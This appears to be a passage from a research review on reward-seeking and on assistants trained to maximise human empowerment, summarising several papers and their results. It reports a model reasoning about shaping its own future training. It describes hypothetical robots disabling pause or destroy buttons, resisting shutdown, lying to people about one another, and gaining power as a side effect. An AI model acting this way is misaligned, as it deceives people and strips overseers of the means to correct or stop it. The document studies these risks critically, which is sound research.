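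Redwood Research proposes going further and deliberately giving models a mild, easily satisfied wish to score well, like a student's wish for good grades. During training, this wish would explain any reward hacking. Afterwards, developers would tell the model that it had full marks whatever it did, leaving it free to act on its other values. This would be reward-seeking without an acquisitive drive, because a model with full marks would have no more reward to gain.

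The proposal was untested when Redwood Research published it. It wouldn't stop a model that hacks by reflex, since there would be no wish to satisfy. A model that had learned to think hard only to raise its score might also stop trying once it had full marks.

### A model that considers its own training

Aiming for a good score now gives a model no reason to consider how training will change it later. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found that GLM-5.3 occasionally does consider this. In some transcripts of ordinary tests that didn't mention training, it reasoned that its outputs might become training data, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

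In these examples, the model appeared to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. A model could use the same reasoning to protect goals they didn't want, by behaving well throughout training to avoid being changed and then acting differently once in use. Højmark and Newman don't report that GLM-5.3 did this.

Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. If they are right, concern with the next score can develop into concern with the more distant future, which would bring a reward-seeker closer to the agents that have a use for lasting power. But they base this guess on reading transcripts and don't trace the habit through training. Testing it would require checking GLM-5.3's checkpoints to see whether sensitivity to the grader appeared before the habit.

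## Assistants trained to increase people's control, not their own

The formula for empowerment works for anyone's actions, so a programmer can reward an agent for increasing a person's control over the future instead of its own. The agent then has a reason to unlock a door for her rather than hold on to the key, as an agent maximising its own empowerment would. Several research groups have trained assistants this way, and their results help show whether a drive for control becomes harmless when it serves someone else.

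### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Most assistants have to guess what a person wants. If a man walks into the kitchen at eight in the morning, a household robot may infer that he wants coffee, and it will be in his way if he came for the scissors. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that such guesses fail when people act less rationally than the assistant assumes, or when their real goal isn't among those it considers. Their assistant doesn't guess. It learns from the reward

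R = R₀ + c × E

where E is the person's empowerment, c is its weight, and R₀ covers anything unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. If boxes block a corridor, this assistant should move the boxes and let the person walk wherever she likes. It gains nothing by opening a door that is too small for her, or a second door to the same room.

Du and colleagues tried this on a grid where four blocks surrounded a simulated person, and only the assistant could move them.

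| How the assistant decides | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every cell as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

The guessing assistants failed when they put a block on the real goal. The person then stopped beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both waited until time ran out. The empowering assistant avoided this but took nearly twice as many steps as the guessing assistant that had a short, correct list of possible goals. Ignoring the goal is therefore a weakness when the goal is easy to find out. If the person said where she was going, an assistant with only the empowerment reward would have no reason to use that information.

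Du and colleagues also tested 20 human players on Lunar Lander, a game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each player shared the controls with an AI copilot that couldn't see the flags. Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a live game, so the researchers simulated ten random flights from each position and used the spread of the end points as a rough substitute. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's reward included this measure, compared with 17 per cent when it didn't. The copilot helped mostly by slowing and steadying the craft.

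When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, sometimes preventing any landing, because a hovering craft can still go in many directions, unlike a landed one. The empowerment-maximising agent at the fork delayed only itself, but this copilot delayed the player. The substitute measure also doesn't separate the player's influence from the copilot's, so it can stay high while the player loses control.

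### Measuring the influence a person actually has

Random simulations estimate a person's influence poorly in more complicated worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train networks to estimate it instead. Their measure, which they call effective empowerment, depends on what the person actually tends to do, as does Song and colleagues' measure for language-model agents.

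Their method uses three networks that turn situations into lists of numbers. One (φ) receives the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action. Another (φ′) receives the same information without the person's action. The third (ψ) receives a later state, s⁺. Training raises the match between each situation and the state that really followed it, and lowers the match with states that followed other situations. The assistant's reward is

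r = [φ(s, a_assistant, a_person) − φ′(s, a_assistant)] · ψ(s⁺)

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The reward is high when knowing the person's action makes the later state much easier to predict. A cook whose assistant keeps the counter clear and the onions within reach has this kind of influence, because what she does next largely decides which dish appears.

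On grids with more blocks, the older method did worse than an assistant that acted at random, while the new method still helped. In the cooking game Overcooked, the new assistant scored 91.3 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69.3 for a random assistant and 5.1 for the older method. In another kitchen, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. The partner was a program trained by imitation, so these results don't show how well the assistant would work with people.

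Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. For a sufficiently far-sighted measure,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

where β describes how reliably the person chooses better actions and e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees the person a certain average reward. But the average is over goals spread evenly across all possible states, which is much like the assumption that Thorstad criticised in the theorems about power-seeking. Real people have particular goals, and many of those goals involve giving up options.

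The researchers give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having a child. It might also discourage them from taking on a mortgage or spending ten years learning the cello. Effective empowerment also gives perfectly predictable behaviour a score of zero, as Song and colleagues' measure does, so an assistant could in principle earn more reward by disrupting a person's habits. Myers and colleagues also warn that somebody has to decide whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce a tool for weakening political opponents.

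### A coding assistant that stops at the next decision

Programmers who use AI suggestions often accept a long block of code and then spend time repairing the one wrong assumption in it. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice. Their method, called Empower, starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and uses a language model to decide how much of what follows the assistant should learn to write. The rule is to take the largest number of tokens i for which

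−log₂ π(next i tokens | text so far) < η

where π is the probability the language model gives to those tokens together, and η is a threshold.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 95, 98, 95 and 30 per cent. The first three have a joint probability of 88 per cent, or 0.18 bits, and all four have a joint probability of 27 per cent, or 1.91 bits. With the threshold η at 0.32, its value in the simulated tests, the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. The user study used a looser threshold of 4, which allows any completion with a probability above one in sixteen. A long completion can come close to that limit even if each token is predictable. For example, twenty tokens that are each 88 per cent likely have a joint probability of about 8 per cent.

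The rule is connected to empowerment because a person's next action can't carry more information about the future than the action itself contains. If the next line is predictable, typing it gives the programmer hardly any influence over what follows. But an unpredictable line doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence either, since the wording of a comment may be hard to predict and still change nothing that comes after it. The rule is therefore better at finding text that isn't worth a programmer's time than at finding decisions that matter. It also doesn't calculate how much more control the programmer gains.

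Eighteen people worked on a Python problem with two versions of the assistant, without knowing which one they were using. They spent 15 minutes with a small Llama model trained using Empower and 15 minutes with the untrained model, whose suggestions the researchers limited to 20 tokens.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
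| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is fairly convincing for such a small study. But these figures work out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, so the advantage was mostly fewer interruptions. People may like an assistant that interrupts less, regardless of the theory behind it. The main results also don't include how often people solved the problem.

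A simulated test partly addresses this objection. Another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues compared Empower with assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. Empower led to more correct programs than any of them, so the benefit seems to come from choosing when to stop, not only from writing less. But the training programs were also solutions to competition problems, written by a language model, and ordinary software may be harder to predict.

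### Other people in the room

These experiments included only the person being helped, so the assistant could not harm anyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander whose interests played no part in the assistant's reward. The study measured the bystander's empowerment with a trained assistant and with one that acted at random, and counted the bystander as disempowered if their empowerment was lower with the trained assistant.

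They generated 400 small grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. On every grid, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often each one disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
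| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of reward mattered most when the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and stopped them. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when estimating the user's prospects, so it had less reason to intervene. This restraint was an accident of the calculation rather than concern for the bystander, and a better model of the bystander might remove it.

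The assistants also did harm in less obvious ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. Another built a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box because the user never needed to go there. That bystander was no worse off than with no assistant, so the case counts as disempowerment only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident.

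One remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 grids, where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's on 106 of them. Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's on 52 per cent of those 106 grids and made no significant difference to it on the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less.

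We would expect the user to be somewhat worse off when two people want the same narrow corridor. But adding the two numbers with equal weight is only one way to divide control, and the grid doesn't show which weights are right. The sum can also be just as high when one person has nearly all the control.

### Adding up everyone's power

Jobst Heitzig, who works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, designed an objective to deal with that problem. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start with a measure of one person's power:

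W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

Here V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if she had it, and the sum is over many goals she might have. The probability allows for her mistakes, her expectations of other people and the robot's behaviour. A choice between two certain outcomes gives her log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives her log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes the robot prefer to give people choices they can rely on.

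The next step combines everyone's power. Leaving out an adjustment for changes over time, the total is

U = −Σ 2^(−W)

where the sum is over people. Two people with one bit each give a total of −(½ + ½) = −1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, her term alone becomes −1, so no amount of extra power for the other person can make up for it.

The protection is weaker when more people are involved. With three people who have one bit each, the total is −1.5. If the robot takes one person's bit and raises the other two to three bits each, the total improves to −1.25. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a general rule for this trade-off. A setting called ξ (xi) multiplies each person's power in the exponent, and it protects someone's last bit against any gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with one bit each. In these examples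 ξ is 1, so the protection holds against only one other person. Protecting someone's last bit against gains by a billion people would require a ξ of about 30, which would make the robot give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

The 2026 paper also derives the formulas from explicit principles, for example that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. Some of the resulting behaviour is attractive. The robot would limit the number of options it offers, because people choose badly from long menus. If a person picks her preferred option e² (about 7.4) times as often as any other single option, the best menu has about six items. In an example with a patient person who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, the robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying.

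The robot also doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It uses what Heitzig and Potham call soft maximisation:

probability of action a ∝ 2^(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term human power the robot expects after the action, in bits, and β sets how strongly it favours better actions. With β at 5, it takes an action that is one bit better 32 times as often. The reason for holding back is that the measure almost certainly misses something about power, and an agent that pushed it to the limit might do great damage to whatever it misses. This gives some protection against small errors. If a mistake in the model makes a harmful action look ten bits better, though, the robot will take that action almost every time.

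So far, the evidence that such a robot helps comes from a very small test. In the 2025 paper, a simulated person stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, even though it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

### Gaining power on someone else's behalf

The robot in that test picked up a key because the key was useful to a person. The same reasoning could lead a more capable assistant to acquire money, computing power or access to other people's systems, and to resist being switched off.

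Heitzig and Potham analyse this with a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. It usually disables the destroy button, because destruction would end its help permanently. A working pause button adds one bit to the person's power, but each pause removes the power added by the robot's help. In one simulation, where that help was worth ten bits, the robot left the pause button working only if it expected the person to press it on fewer than about one in eleven opportunities. A more helpful robot would disable the button at an even lower expected rate of pausing, which is awkward when people may want to stop a system precisely because it has become so capable.

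In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham also concede that the robot might manipulate what people believe about one another. Suppose several farmers share a pasture, and each will overgraze it if he expects the others to. The robot could protect everyone's future choices by persuading each farmer that the others are holding back, whether or not they are. They suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour, which might discourage this particular kind of lie.

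The gap in power between the robot and any individual could also widen. If the robot does research and shares all its results, people may understand only some of them, while the robot can use them all. Heitzig and Potham call this inadvertent power-seeking. Their objective doesn't discourage it because it counts only human power, so a one-bit gain for a person would count as a success even if the robot gained a hundred bits.

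They argue that such effects may not be undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as the objective measures it. That defence depends on the robot's measurements being right. A robot with a mistaken model of people could disable its pause button because it calculates that this would benefit them, and they would lose a way to correct the mistake. The 2025 paper's list of expected behaviours included not disempowering humans, "by definition", but the 2026 list omits this.

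Ellis and colleagues say that an assistant that empowers itself would be a general power-seeking agent, but they argue that work on human–AI collaboration doesn't pose this risk. That is reasonable for their own method, which teaches a model to finish predictable lines of code and doesn't reward it for planning ahead, but doubtful for the wider approach of rewarding assistants for empowering people. Such a reward removes an assistant's intrinsic reason to seek power, but an assistant that plans far ahead still has instrumental reasons, and having more people to help may add to them.

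Designers could also give the robot a reason to avoid gaining power. Heitzig and Potham suggest making it plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down or even of turning against human power. It would then have to consider what would happen to people who had come to depend on it, and its own power would count as a possible danger to them. It doesn't count as one in any of the rewards these researchers have tested.
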